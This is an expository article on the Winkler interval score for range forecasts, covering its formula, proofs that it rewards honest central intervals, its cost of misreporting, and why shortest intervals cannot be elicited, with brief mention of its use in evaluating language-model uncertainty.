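# The Winkler interval score: whether it rewards honest uncertainty intervals, and whether it is safe to train or test AI models on it

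## The interval score and what a proper scoring rule is

The interval score is a formula for grading forecasts given as ranges. A forecaster states a lower bound, an upper bound and the probability that the true value will lie between them. Once the true value is known, the score is the width of the range plus, if the value falls outside the range, a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest bound. Lower scores are better. Many authors call the formula the Winkler score, after Robert Winkler, who analysed losses of this kind in 1972. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) note in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that organisers of large forecasting competitions have used versions of it. Researchers now apply it to the ranges that language models state.

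In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about future quantities. One question was about the silver supply deficit in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. Suppose three models had answered "100 to 150", "120 to 150" and "150 to 180". The first interval contains the true figure, the second misses it by 2.4 and the third by 32.4.

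### The formula

Write l and u for the two bounds, y for the outcome, and α (alpha) for the probability that the interval leaves outside, so that a 90% interval has α = 0.1. The interval score is then

```
S = (u − l)
    + (2/α) × (l − y)   if y < l
    + (2/α) × (y − u)   if y > u
```

At α = 0.1 the factor 2/α is 20, so each unit by which an interval misses the truth adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. The answer "100 to 150" scores its width, 50. The near miss, "120 to 150", scores 30 + 20 × 2.4 = 78. The far miss has the same width and scores 30 + 20 × 32.4 = 678. A narrow interval that just misses can still beat a wide one that contains the truth. For example, "118 to 130" would have scored 12 + 20 × 0.4 = 20 and beaten "100 to 150". The factor rises with the stated confidence, from 4 for a 50% interval to 40 for a 95% interval and 200 for a 99% interval.

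A forecaster's 90% interval is based on a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the possible values. A quantile is the value below which a given share of that distribution lies. If a forecaster gives the silver deficit a 5% chance of falling below 95 and a 5% chance of exceeding 160, their 5% quantile is 95 and their 95% quantile is 160. An honest forecaster with these beliefs should state the range from 95 to 160, the central 90% interval, which leaves equal probability on each side. In general, the central 1 − α interval runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile.

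Many other ranges also contain 90% of the forecaster's probability, such as the range from the 2% to the 92% quantile. The narrowest is called the shortest interval. It is the same as the central interval when the belief is symmetric with a single peak, but the two generally differ when the belief is lopsided. A request for "a 90% interval" therefore doesn't specify which range to report, and the forecaster's best answer depends on the score.

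The interval score can also be written as a sum of separate scores for the two endpoints, each treated as a quantile forecast. The standard loss for a forecast of a single quantile is the pinball loss. For the quantile at level p, with report x and outcome y, it equals p × (y − x) when the outcome is above the report and (1 − p) × (x − y) when it is below. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, write the interval score as 2/α times the sum of two pinball losses, one for l at level α/2 and one for u at level 1 − α/2. For the answer "120 to 150", the lower bound is 2.4 above the outcome, so its loss is 0.95 × 2.4 = 2.28. The upper bound is 32.4 above the outcome, so its loss is 0.05 × 32.4 = 1.62. The sum is 3.90, and 20 times that is 78, as before.

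### Why coverage and width are poor targets on their own

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so calibrated 90% intervals have coverage near 90%. Sharpness is the narrowness of the intervals, and it depends only on the forecasts.

A forecaster can reach any coverage target without knowing anything. As Qin and Andriushchenko point out, an infinitely wide interval always contains the truth. To hit exactly 90%, a forecaster can give an extremely wide range on nine questions out of ten and an impossible one on the tenth. Honest errors can also cancel out, since intervals that are too wide on easy questions and too narrow on hard ones may average out to the right coverage. Allen and colleagues therefore regard an overall coverage check as weak.

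Coverage also fails to separate forecasters who know different amounts. *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables* (Gneiting, 2004) describes a game in which each round has its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. The first forecaster knows the mean of each round. The second knows only the long-run pattern and states a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every time. Both forecasters' central 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time in the long run, but their average widths are 3.29 for the first and 4.65 for the second. The interval score reflects this difference in knowledge, with expected scores of about 4.13 and 5.83.

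Judging intervals by width alone fails in the opposite direction, because a single point has no width and would score best. Landon and Singpurwalla (2007), in *Choosing a Coverage Probability for Prediction Intervals*, illustrate the trade-off between width and coverage with a university that must budget for the first-year students who will return for a second year. A wide interval ties up reserves, but a narrow one risks missing the actual number.

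A simulation in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, shows that requiring the right coverage and then preferring the narrowest intervals can still go wrong. At each step, the next value of the simulated quantity follows a normal distribution with mean X/2 and standard deviation |1 + X/2|, where X is the current value, so some steps are much harder to forecast than others. Three methods each produced 100,000 intervals at the 95% level.

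| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central interval of the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| One fixed interval, taken from the long-run distribution | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Interval built for the smallest average width at 95% overall coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method has the smallest width and practically the same coverage as the others. It achieves this by shrinking to a single point when the spread is largest, which amounts to giving up on the hardest steps, where a genuine 95% interval would need the most width. Those misses are large, and under the interval score they cost more than the saved width is worth. The central interval of the true distribution comes out ahead. (Gneiting and Raftery print these scores with a minus sign, because they treat a score as a reward.)

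### Proper, strictly proper, strictly consistent

A simulation with one process cannot show that honesty is always the best strategy, so a general argument needs the terms of scoring rule theory. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and the outcome that follows. A bad forecast can score well by luck, so the theory uses the expected score, which is the average score a forecast would earn if outcomes followed a given distribution.

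Gneiting describes a forecaster who supplies a company with forecasts and pays a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The company wants the forecaster's best assessment, but the forecaster may not report it. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the simplest example. A forecaster states a probability p that an event will happen, and the score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster's real probability is q, the expected score is

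q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only the honest report gets the best expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. The first term is also the excess score, which is how much worse a report's expected score is than the best report's.

Small changes can destroy this property. If the plain distance |p − y| replaces the square, a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and a better score, 0.30, for saying 100%, so the altered rule rewards false certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in the first version of their paper, discuss a criterion closer in shape to the interval score. It adds the squared error of the forecast mean to the variance that the forecaster states. Stating a larger variance never reduces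 the error term, so the best report is a single point with no uncertainty. The interval score avoids this particular problem because a wider interval reduces the penalty when the outcome lands outside it.

The same version includes a case study of the effect an improper rule can have on real forecasts. Five runs of one weather model, each started from a different weather centre's estimate of the initial conditions, predicted sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Their predictions lay too close together, with a typical error 1.55 times the typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by a factor r and looked for the r with the best average score over 16,015 records. Under four proper rules, the best r was between 1.62 and 2.41, which correctly widened the forecast. Another rule, which is improper, scored each forecast by the probability it had placed within one millibar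 of the observed pressure. Under that rule, the best r was 0.02, which narrowed the forecast to near certainty.

The difference between proper and strictly proper rules matters because a proper rule can still give no reason to be honest. For example, a rule that gives every report the same score is proper, since no report scores better than the honest one.

Both definitions assume that the forecaster reports a whole distribution. An interval consists of only two numbers, and many distributions share the same two quantiles, so no score for an interval can single out one distribution. For features of a distribution, such as its mean or a pair of quantiles, statisticians call a score consistent if reporting the true feature gives the best expected score, and strictly consistent if only the true feature does so (Brehmer and Gneiting). The claim that the interval score is strictly proper is defensible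 if it means that the score is strictly consistent for the two quantiles that bound the central interval.

### Where the score comes from

The formula grew out of decision theory, where the task is finding the interval that minimises a stated loss. Brehmer and Gneiting include a 1968 paper by Aitchison and Dunsmore, *Linear-loss interval estimation of location and scale parameters*, and Winkler's 1972 article among the early work. Rice, Lumley and Szpiro write in *Trading Bias for Precision* (2008) that Winkler treated the endpoints as an underestimate and an overestimate of the unknown value and derived the best intervals under such losses.

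Rice and colleagues study the loss αr + D, where r is half the width of the interval and D is the distance by which it misses. Multiplying this loss by 2/α gives the interval score. They read α as the trade-off between width and misses. At α = 0.1, one unit of miss is as bad as ten units of half-width, and under mild conditions the best report is the central 90% interval. Other penalties lead to other coverages. In their student example, Landon and Singpurwalla penalized the square root of the width and applied a squared penalty to misses, and found a best interval 62 students wide with a coverage of about 88%. With the interval score, someone instead chooses the coverage first, and the factor 2/α sets the penalty for a miss to match.

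Recent work usually cites section 6.2 of the published paper, Gneiting and Raftery (2007). Its claim is more modest than the words "strictly proper" in the title suggest. In the 2005 revision, section 6.1 deals with a forecaster who quotes one or more quantiles. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule proper for this task if the true quantiles do at least as well, in expectation, as any other numbers. They restrict the definition to distributions with finite moments of all orders and a strictly increasing distribution function, which guarantees that each quantile is a single value. Their theorem for one quantile at level p, with report r and outcome x, covers every reward of the form

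p × s(r) + h(x), plus s(x) − s(r) if x ≤ r,

where s is any function that never decreases and h is arbitrary. All such rewards are proper. But a function that never decreases may be constant, and then the report drops out of the formula altogether. The theorem therefore includes rules with no incentive in them, and it cannot establish strictness as it stands.

A corollary extends the result to sums over several quantiles. Section 6.2 applies it to the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles with s(x) = 2x/α, which gives the interval score with a minus sign in front. The 2004 version uses a different scale, 2α times the width plus 4 times the miss, but ranks reports identically for a given α. Gneiting and Raftery call the score proper and intuitively appealing. They note that Hamill and Wilks, who used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995, could see no obvious way to game it, and they take the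 score's propriety as confirmation. They do not call it strictly proper there. Under their definition of proper, a dishonest interval cannot beat the honest one but can tie with it.

Tests of language models now rely on this property. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses the score as its main metric to evaluate models whose nominal 99% intervals contained the truth only about 65% of the time. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude from propriety that the best strategy under the score is to estimate uncertainty honestly. That conclusion depends on whether the interval score is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest central interval earns the best expected score, and, if it is, whether that makes the score a safe target for models in testing or training.

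## Proof that the honest central interval minimises the expected score

How the expected score changes as each endpoint moves determines whether any other report can tie with the honest central interval. The forecaster's cumulative distribution function F gives the probability F(t) that the outcome will be t or less. The honest lower and upper bounds are the values at which F reaches α/2 and 1 − α/2. If these two values are unique and the forecaster's belief has a finite mean, the honest interval is the only report that minimises the expected score.

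### The slope at each endpoint

Suppose a forecaster stating a 90% interval considers raising the lower bound l by a small amount ε. This narrows the interval, which lowers the score by ε whatever the outcome. But if the outcome falls below l, the miss grows by ε and the penalty by 20ε. The forecaster's probability that the outcome falls below l is F(l), so the expected score changes by 20 × F(l) × ε − ε. If F(l) is 2%, the change is −0.6ε and the forecaster should raise the bound. If F(l) is 10%, the change is +ε and the forecaster should lower it. The two effects cancel when F(l) is 5%.

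The same argument applies to the upper bound u. Raising u by ε adds ε to the width and removes 20ε of penalty if the outcome lies above u, which happens with probability 1 − F(u). These effects cancel on average when that probability is 5%.

For a general α, with Y standing for the uncertain outcome and E for the expectation under the forecaster's belief, the expected score and its slopes are

```
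E[S] = (u − l) + (2/α) E[max(l − Y, 0)] + (2/α) E[max(Y − u, 0)]

slope in l:   (2/α) F(l) − 1
slope in u:   1 − (2/α) (1 − F(u))
```

*Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) derives the same slopes in an appendix by splitting the expectation into three integrals, for outcomes below, inside and above the interval. Setting both slopes to zero gives F(l) = α/2 and F(u) = 1 − α/2, so l and u are the endpoints of the honest central interval.

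The point where the slopes are zero is a minimum rather than a maximum because F never decreases. The slope in l is therefore negative below the α/2 quantile and positive above it, so the expected score falls until l reaches the quantile and rises afterwards. The same holds for u at the 1 − α/2 quantile. This is true for a belief of any shape, including one that is lopsided or has several peaks. The forecaster in the silver example, whose 5% and 95% quantiles are 95 and 160, should state those two numbers however the rest of their probability is spread.

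### Two quantile forecasts in one score

The slope in l does not depend on u, and the slope in u does not depend on l, because the interval score is 2/α times the sum of two pinball losses, one in l and one in u, an identity that Allen and colleagues use. If y lies inside the interval, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. If y lies below l, they are (1 − α/2)(l − y) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (l − y) + (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the penalty. The case where y lies above u is symmetric.

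The expected score splits into one term for each endpoint, so a forecaster cannot make up for a bad lower bound by adjusting the upper one. Suppose the forecaster must use a lower bound that the outcome cannot fall below. Putting the upper bound at their 90% quantile would give 90% coverage, but the expected score is still lowest at the 95% quantile, which gives 95% coverage.

*Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Kim, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) uses a decomposition that gives another way to see why each pinball loss favours the true quantile. We can treat the report as a set of bets, one at every threshold θ on the number line. For the 5% quantile, a report above θ loses 0.95 if the outcome is θ or less, and a report at or below θ loses 0.05 if the outcome is higher than θ. The losing bets are at the thresholds that lie between the two, so adding up their losses gives 0.95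 or 0.05 times the distance between the report and the outcome, which is the pinball loss.

At any single threshold θ, the expected cost is 0.95 × F(θ) for a report above θ and 0.05 × (1 − F(θ)) for a report at or below it. The first minus the second is F(θ) − 0.05, so a report above θ has the lower expected cost when F(θ) is less than 5%, and a report at or below θ has the lower expected cost when F(θ) is more than 5%. Only the 5% quantile gives the lower expected cost at every threshold.

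These bets correspond to real decisions. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a hospital must decide whether to expand its capacity before a possible surge in COVID-19 cases. If expanding costs a twentieth of what an unprepared surge would cost, the hospital should expand whenever the chance of exceeding its capacity is above 5%. That is the same as expanding whenever the 95% quantile for patient numbers, which is the upper bound of an honest 90% interval, is above capacity.

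Because the endpoints are separate, a forecaster could state them in the wrong order, which would make the width u − l negative. Kim and colleagues prove that the forecaster cannot gain by doing this. When two pinball losses have equal weight, putting crossed reports back in order lowers their sum by the gap between the reports times the difference between the two quantile levels. For a 90% interval, the levels differ by 0.9 and the sum is multiplied by 2/α = 20, so the score falls by 18 times the gap.

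In the silver example, where the outcome was 117.6, the answer "150 to 120" would have a width of −30 and a penalty of 20 × 32.4 = 648, for a score of 618. The same numbers in the right order score 78, which is 540 (18 × 30) lower. This difference is the same for every outcome. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that sorting also never worsens the score when a forecaster reports many quantiles at once. Equal weights matter, though, because under Kim and colleagues' conditions, crossed endpoints could beat sorted ones for some outcomes if one endpoint's loss in a 90% interval counted more than 19 times as much as the other's.

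### When the best report is unique

Gneiting and Raftery's theorem allowed ties because its function s could be constant, but the s in the interval score is strictly increasing. Brehmer and Gneiting show that strictly increasing functions with positive weights give a strictly consistent score for the two quantiles, and they state the result for the interval score on distributions with a finite mean. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) derives the same result from the strict consistency of the two quantile losses.

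Strict consistency allows reports to tie if each is correct, and a quantile has several correct values when F is flat at exactly that quantile's level. Brehmer and Gneiting's example is a belief about a count that puts probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 on the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, and the endpoints should be the 10% and 90% quantiles. F equals 0.1 from 0 until it jumps at 1, so both 0 and 1 are 10% quantiles. Likewise, both 2 and 3 are 90% quantiles, so there are four honest central intervals.

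| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The interval from 1 to 2 misses by 1 with probability 0.2, and each unit of miss adds 10 to the score, so its expected penalty is 2. Widening the interval at either end adds 1 to the width and removes 1 from the expected penalty. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that no consistent score can favour the shortest of the four intervals, or the one with the highest coverage, even though an organiser might prefer it, because consistency gives every correct report the same expected score. Incorrect reports still have worse expected scores, such as 7 for the interval from 0 to 1.

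Discrete beliefs do not always produce ties. If the same forecaster states a 70% interval, the relevant levels are 15% and 85%. F jumps past 15% at 1 and past 85% at 2, so the interval from 1 to 2 is the only best report. Its coverage is 80% rather than the requested 70%, which is unavoidable with so few possible values.

Continuous quantities can have ties too, if the forecaster's belief has a gap. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a company has exactly a 5% chance of losing a court case, and that its share price will be below 40 if it loses and above 60 otherwise. Raising the lower bound of a 90% interval from 40 to 60 narrows the interval by 20. It also increases the miss by 20 if the company loses, which, at a penalty of 20 per unit, adds 20 × 20 × 0.05 = 20 to the expected score. The two bounds therefore have the same expected score. The tie disappears if the chance of losing is 4% or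 6%.

### Why the mean must be finite

The other condition concerns beliefs with very heavy tails. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal distribution in the middle, but its tails shrink so slowly that it has no mean. For the standard Cauchy distribution, the chance of exceeding a large value t is about 1/(πt). Its 5% and 95% quantiles are −6.31 and 6.31, so an honest 90% interval exists and is unique.

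The expected size of a miss above u is the area under the tail probability 1 − F(t) from u onwards. For a Cauchy belief, this area grows without limit, with the logarithm of the distance covered. If outcomes beyond a cap of 1,000 on each side are recorded at the cap, the honest interval has an expected score of about 77, of which its width accounts for only 12.6. Raising the cap to one million raises the expected score to about 165. Without a cap, every interval has an infinite expected score, so the honest interval ties with an absurd report such as "0 to 1".

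The honest quantiles still do best when reports are compared by the difference between their scores, which is bounded and so has a finite expectation. Under the standard Cauchy belief, the interval from −1 to 1 scores worse than the honest interval by about 11.2 on average. An organiser could therefore restore the incentive by subtracting the score of one fixed reference interval from every forecaster's score. The subtracted amount depends only on the outcome, so it never changes which of two reports did better on a question. *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression* (2021) similarly works with two versions of the quantile loss that differ only by the outcome itself.

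Any belief that limits the outcome to a bounded range has a finite mean, so few practical questions violate that condition. But if the belief is close to a Cauchy distribution over a very wide range, a few enormous misses can still dominate the average score.

### The cost of misreporting

The slopes also show how much a dishonest interval costs. The slope in l equals (2/α)(F(l) − α/2), and adding it up from the true quantile to the reported bound gives the excess score for that endpoint. Write q for the true α/2 quantile and r for the true 1 − α/2 quantile. Then

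```
excess score = (2/α) × ∫ |F(t) − α/2| dt          between q and l
             + (2/α) × ∫ |F(t) − (1 − α/2)| dt    between r and u
```

Each integral is the area between the curve F and a horizontal line at the required level. It adds up the expected loss from the bets described above at every threshold where the report is on the wrong side. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, prove the formula for a single quantile, including for distributions that put positive probability on single points. They also prove that the best reports are exactly the true quantiles if the lowest expected loss is finite.

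Under this formula, intervals that are too narrow can raise the expected score far more than intervals that are too wide. Below the α/2 quantile, F lies between 0 and α/2, so moving the lower bound outwards by one unit adds at most the one unit of extra width to the expected score. Moving the bound inwards by one unit can add up to 2/α − 1 units, which is 19 for a 90% interval.

For a standard normal belief with density φ and distribution function Φ, an interval from −c to c has an expected miss of φ(c) − c(1 − Φ(c)) on each side. At α = 0.1, the expected score is therefore 2c + 40[φ(c) − c(1 − Φ(c))]. At the honest value, c = 1.645, this reduces to 40φ(1.645), or 4.13.

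| Reported interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score | Excess score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 68% | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 1.21 (29%) |
| ±1.4 | 84% | 2.80 | 1.47 | 4.27 | 0.14 (3.4%) |
| ±1.645 (honest) | 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 | 0 |
| ±1.9 | 94% | 3.80 | 0.44 | 4.24 | 0.12 (2.8%) |
| ±2.5 | 99% | 5.00 | 0.08 | 5.08 | 0.95 (23%) |

The percentages are the same for a normal belief with any mean and standard deviation. Stating ±1 standard deviation instead of ±1.645 raises the expected score substantially. But if a forecaster's "90%" intervals have 84% or 94% coverage, the expected score is only about 3% above the minimum.

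The expected score changes little near the honest report because its slope there is zero. Close to a quantile where the density is f, F moves away from the required level at the rate f, so an endpoint error of d raises the expected score above its minimum by about f × d²/α. For the standard normal at α = 0.1, an error of d at both ends produces an excess of about 2.06 × d². Halving the error therefore cuts the excess to about a quarter. Steinwart and Christmann prove a general bound of this kind, under which the excess grows at least as fast as the square of the error when the density stays above some positive value. If the belief puts positive probability on the quantile itself, the excess grows in proportion to the error instead. This happens with the 70% interval in the counting example, where the expected score is 2.33 at the best report, 2.50 if the lower bound moves from 1 to 0.5, and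 2.67 if it moves to 0.

The expected score is nearly flat around its minimum, so forecasters who make small errors in judging their own uncertainty hardly affect their results. The score therefore gives only a weak incentive to remove those errors, and an average score is a poor tool for detecting them. Suppose one forecaster states ±1.4 and another states ±1.645 on independent questions where both have the correct standard normal belief. Scores vary so much between questions that an evaluator needs roughly 500 of them before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Coverage is easy to game, but it detects this error sooner. The expected shortfall from 90% coverage for the ±1.4 intervals is twice its standard error after about 140 questions.

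Differences in knowledge usually affect the score more than modest misreporting does. Allen and colleagues split the average interval score into three parts. They start with the score of someone who knows only the long-run distribution, subtract the improvement that the information in the forecasts makes possible, and add a penalty for miscalibration. The penalty is how much higher the stated intervals score, on average, than the true quantiles given those intervals. In Gneiting's game, knowing the mean of each round improves the expected score by 1.71. A forecaster who knows the mean but states intervals that reach 1.4 on either side of it, instead of the honest 1.645, loses only 0.14 of that 1.71.

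The proof also assumes that the forecaster can choose both endpoints freely for every outcome. A statistical model often cannot, and then the intervals with the best average score may not have the right coverage. In the Pacific Northwest weather study, Gneiting and Raftery also built interval forecasts by multiplying the spread of the model runs by one common factor. The 90% intervals reached 90% coverage at a factor of 2.11, but they had their best average score at a narrower 1.72. For the 50% intervals, the factors were 1.78 and 1.56. This is probably because some records had almost no spread between the runs. Intervals for those records miss often, and each miss lowers coverage as much as a miss in any other record. But changing the common factor barely moves their endpoints, so these records have little influence on which factor scores best.

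## Which intervals, and how much of a belief, the score can elicit

Many intervals hold 90% of a forecaster's belief, but the interval score rewards only the central one, so an honest 90% interval can still score worse than necessary. Suppose a forecaster believes that a delivery's delay, in weeks, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The chance that the delay exceeds t weeks is e^(−t), and short delays are more likely than long ones. The central 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00, so it leaves out the shortest delays, which are the most likely. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30.

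For this belief, the expected miss above an upper bound u is also e^(−u). The central interval has an expected miss of 0.050 above and 0.001 below, so its expected score is 2.94 + 20 × 0.051 = 3.97. No outcome can fall below the shortest interval, but its expected miss above is 0.10, so its expected score is 2.30 + 20 × 0.10 = 4.30.

| Interval for the delay | Chance of falling below | Chance of falling above | Width | Expected score |
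|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 3.00 (central) | 5% | 5% | 2.94 | 3.97 |
| 0 to 2.30 (shortest) | 0% | 10% | 2.30 | 4.30 |
| 0.08 to 3.93 (shortest for the logarithm of the delay) | 8% | 2% | 3.85 | 4.31 |
| 0.05 to 2.50 (87% coverage) | 5% | 8% | 2.45 | 4.12 |

The last interval in the table is too narrow to be an honest 90% interval, yet it scores better than two intervals that are honest. The interval from 0.08 to 3.93 shows another problem, that the shortest interval depends on the scale. A forecaster who works in logarithms and converts the endpoints back to weeks gets a different interval from one who works in weeks. The central interval doesn't have this problem, because an increasing transformation maps each quantile to the corresponding quantile.

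Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, give an example in which an interval that is worse in both width and coverage gets the better score. The belief is a lopsided distribution between 0 and 1, and the stated probability is 75%. The shortest interval with the right coverage runs from 0 to 0.13. A competitor tries to state the central interval but puts both endpoints slightly too high, at 0.02 and 0.21. This interval is wider and has only 70% coverage, but its expected score is 0.26, which is better than the shortest interval's 0.29 because lower scores are better. Askanazi and colleagues explain that the two forecasters have different targets, and the score measures closeness only to the central interval.

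An organiser who uses the interval score should therefore ask explicitly for the 5% and 95% quantiles. The organiser can elicit other pairs by changing the penalties. For example, a penalty of 10 per unit above the upper bound rewards reporting the 90% quantile instead of the 95% quantile. But the organiser must fix the pair in advance, so the score generally can't elicit the shortest interval, whose quantiles depend on the shape of the forecaster's belief.

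### Why "any interval with 90% coverage" fails

Statisticians call a feature of a belief elicitable if at least one score is strictly consistent for it. The central interval is elicitable. Brehmer and Gneiting examine whether any score gives its best expected value to every interval with 90% coverage, or only to the shortest one. They start with a test that every elicitable feature must pass.

The test considers a forecaster who thinks that a coin toss will decide which of two distributions an outcome comes from. Their belief is an equal mixture of the two, so the expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores under the two distributions. If some report is correct for both distributions, it has the best expected score under each, and therefore the best average. Any report that is wrong for at least one of them has a worse expected score under that distribution and no better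 one under the other, so its average is worse. When a report that is correct for both exists, the correct reports for the mixture must therefore be exactly those that are correct for both distributions. This requirement is a refined form of the convex-level-set property.

Asking for any interval with 90% coverage fails the test. Two beliefs about a quantity between 0 and 30 show this. Each belief spreads its probability evenly within each of the three ranges in the table.

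| Belief | 0 to 10 | 10 to 20 | 20 to 30 | Coverage of "0 to 20" | Coverage of "10 to 30" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 85% | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 75% | 15% | 85% | 90% |
| Equal mixture of A and B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The report "10 to 30" is correct for both A and B, and "0 to 20" is correct for neither. Any strictly consistent score must therefore give "10 to 30" the better expected score under both beliefs, and so also under their mixture. But both reports have 90% coverage under the mixture, so they should tie there, and no score can meet both requirements.

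Asking a forecaster for more information can work where asking for one interval fails. In *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019) distinguish between asking for one correct answer and asking for the complete set of correct answers. They prove that, under mild conditions, a feature with several correct answers can be elicitable in at most one of these two ways. A quantile is elicitable as a single answer, but the intervals with at least 90% coverage are elicitable only as a complete set, so the forecaster would have to supply the matching upper bound for every possible lower bound. Fissler and colleagues also show that a single interval becomes elicitable if the organiser fixes one endpoint as a constant. For the delivery delay, the organiser could get the shortest interval by fixing the lower bound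 at zero and asking for the 90% quantile, but would have to know already that the belief is densest at zero.

### The shortest interval

Askanazi and colleagues describe a researcher who receives two long series of 90% intervals and the outcomes, but doesn't know which quantiles the forecasters had in mind. The researcher wants a loss whose expected value is lowest for the shortest interval with the right coverage. The researcher must be able to compute the loss without knowing the distribution that produces the outcomes, since nobody knows it.

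The obvious candidate subtracts a penalty for width and adds a fixed reward if the interval contains the outcome. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per unit of width and the reward is 1. If the delay has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best report is the interval from 0 to 2.30, which has the desired 90% coverage. If the mean is 2, the best report runs from 0 to 3.22 and has only 80% coverage. If the mean is 10 or more, the penalty for any width exceeds the expected reward, so the best report is a single point. The penalty would have to be different for each distribution. Askanazi and colleagues show that all losses based only on width and on whether the interval contains the outcome share this defect. They call the problem "perhaps unsolvable" and recommend that forecasters report whole distributions instead.

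Brehmer and Gneiting then proved that no suitable score exists for several broad classes of distributions. For counts, the mixture test is enough to show this. Suppose one belief puts probabilities of 4%, 87% and 4% on the values 1, 2 and 3, and another puts 4%, 87% and 2% on them, with the rest on values further out. Under the first belief, "1 to 2" and "2 to 3" both have 91% coverage, so both are shortest 90% intervals. Under the second, "2 to 3" has only 89% coverage, so only "1 to 2" is correct. In an equal mixture of the two beliefs, "2 to 3" has exactly 90% coverage and is therefore correct. This fails the test, which allows only reports that are correct for both beliefs.

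The shortest interval passes the mixture test for continuous distributions, so Brehmer and Gneiting argue instead from the fact that an expected score changes gradually as a belief changes, while the shortest interval can jump. In an example they take from Frongillo and Kash, one belief spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% between 2 and 5, so its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1. Another belief spreads the 90% between 0 and 2 instead, so its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 2.

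If the forecaster gives the second belief even 1% weight, the coverage of "0 to 1" drops just below 90%. The gap between 1 and 2 contains so little probability that the interval must extend to 2 to reach 90%. A strictly consistent score would therefore have to prefer "0 to 1" under the first belief and "0 to 2" under every mixture, however small the second belief's weight. But the difference between the two expected scores changes linearly with that weight, so a strict preference for "0 to 1" under the first belief must persist when the weight is small enough.

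Brehmer and Gneiting extended this argument to any class of distributions that contains one member with gaps around its shortest interval, together with its shifted and stretched copies and their mixtures. They left open whether a score exists for classes in which every value has positive density, such as mixtures of normal distributions. Their proof doesn't apply there because it requires a gap with zero probability.

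A result about the mode, the point of highest density, gives some reason for pessimism about the open case, because the shortest interval shrinks to the mode as the stated probability approaches zero. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) shows that no score elicits the mode, even if every allowed belief has a continuous density with a single peak. The proof uses densities that are almost flat between two points, with a tiny peak that can be anywhere in between. For a score to elicit the mode, reporting the peak's true position must always give the best expected score. As the densities become flatter, they approach the same uniform distribution wherever the peak is, so any two positions must have the same expected score under that uniform distribution. This holds for every stretch of the number line, so the score cannot depend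 on the report. The result covers only the limiting case, so it does not settle the question for a 90% interval.

An organiser can sometimes get around such results by asking for other features. For example, the variance is not elicitable, but it can be calculated from the mean and the mean of the square, which are both elicitable. Dearborn and Frongillo showed in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) that this indirect approach does not work for the mode.

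### Intervals of fixed width

The request becomes easy if the organiser fixes the width and asks for the most probable interval of that width, which Brehmer and Gneiting call the modal interval. A score of 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss elicits it, because the expected score is the probability of a miss. For the delivery delay and a width of 2 weeks, the best report is "0 to 2", which has 86% coverage.

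Every other strictly consistent score for the modal interval is a rescaled copy of this one, possibly with an added term that depends only on the outcome. Brehmer and Gneiting prove this by comparing two reported intervals that don't overlap. If the two reports scored differently at some outcomes outside both intervals, moving probability among those outcomes could change which report did better without changing which interval was more probable. So all misses must count equally. By the same reasoning, it cannot matter where inside an interval the outcome falls. The reward for a hit must also be the same for every interval, or the score would favour some locations over others.

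A modal interval shows where the forecaster thinks the outcome is most likely to be, but the organiser sets its width, so the width doesn't measure the forecaster's uncertainty. It matches the shortest 90% interval if the organiser chooses the right width, which is 2.30 weeks for the delay. To choose that width deliberately, the organiser would have to know it already, but it is part of what the 90% interval is meant to reveal.

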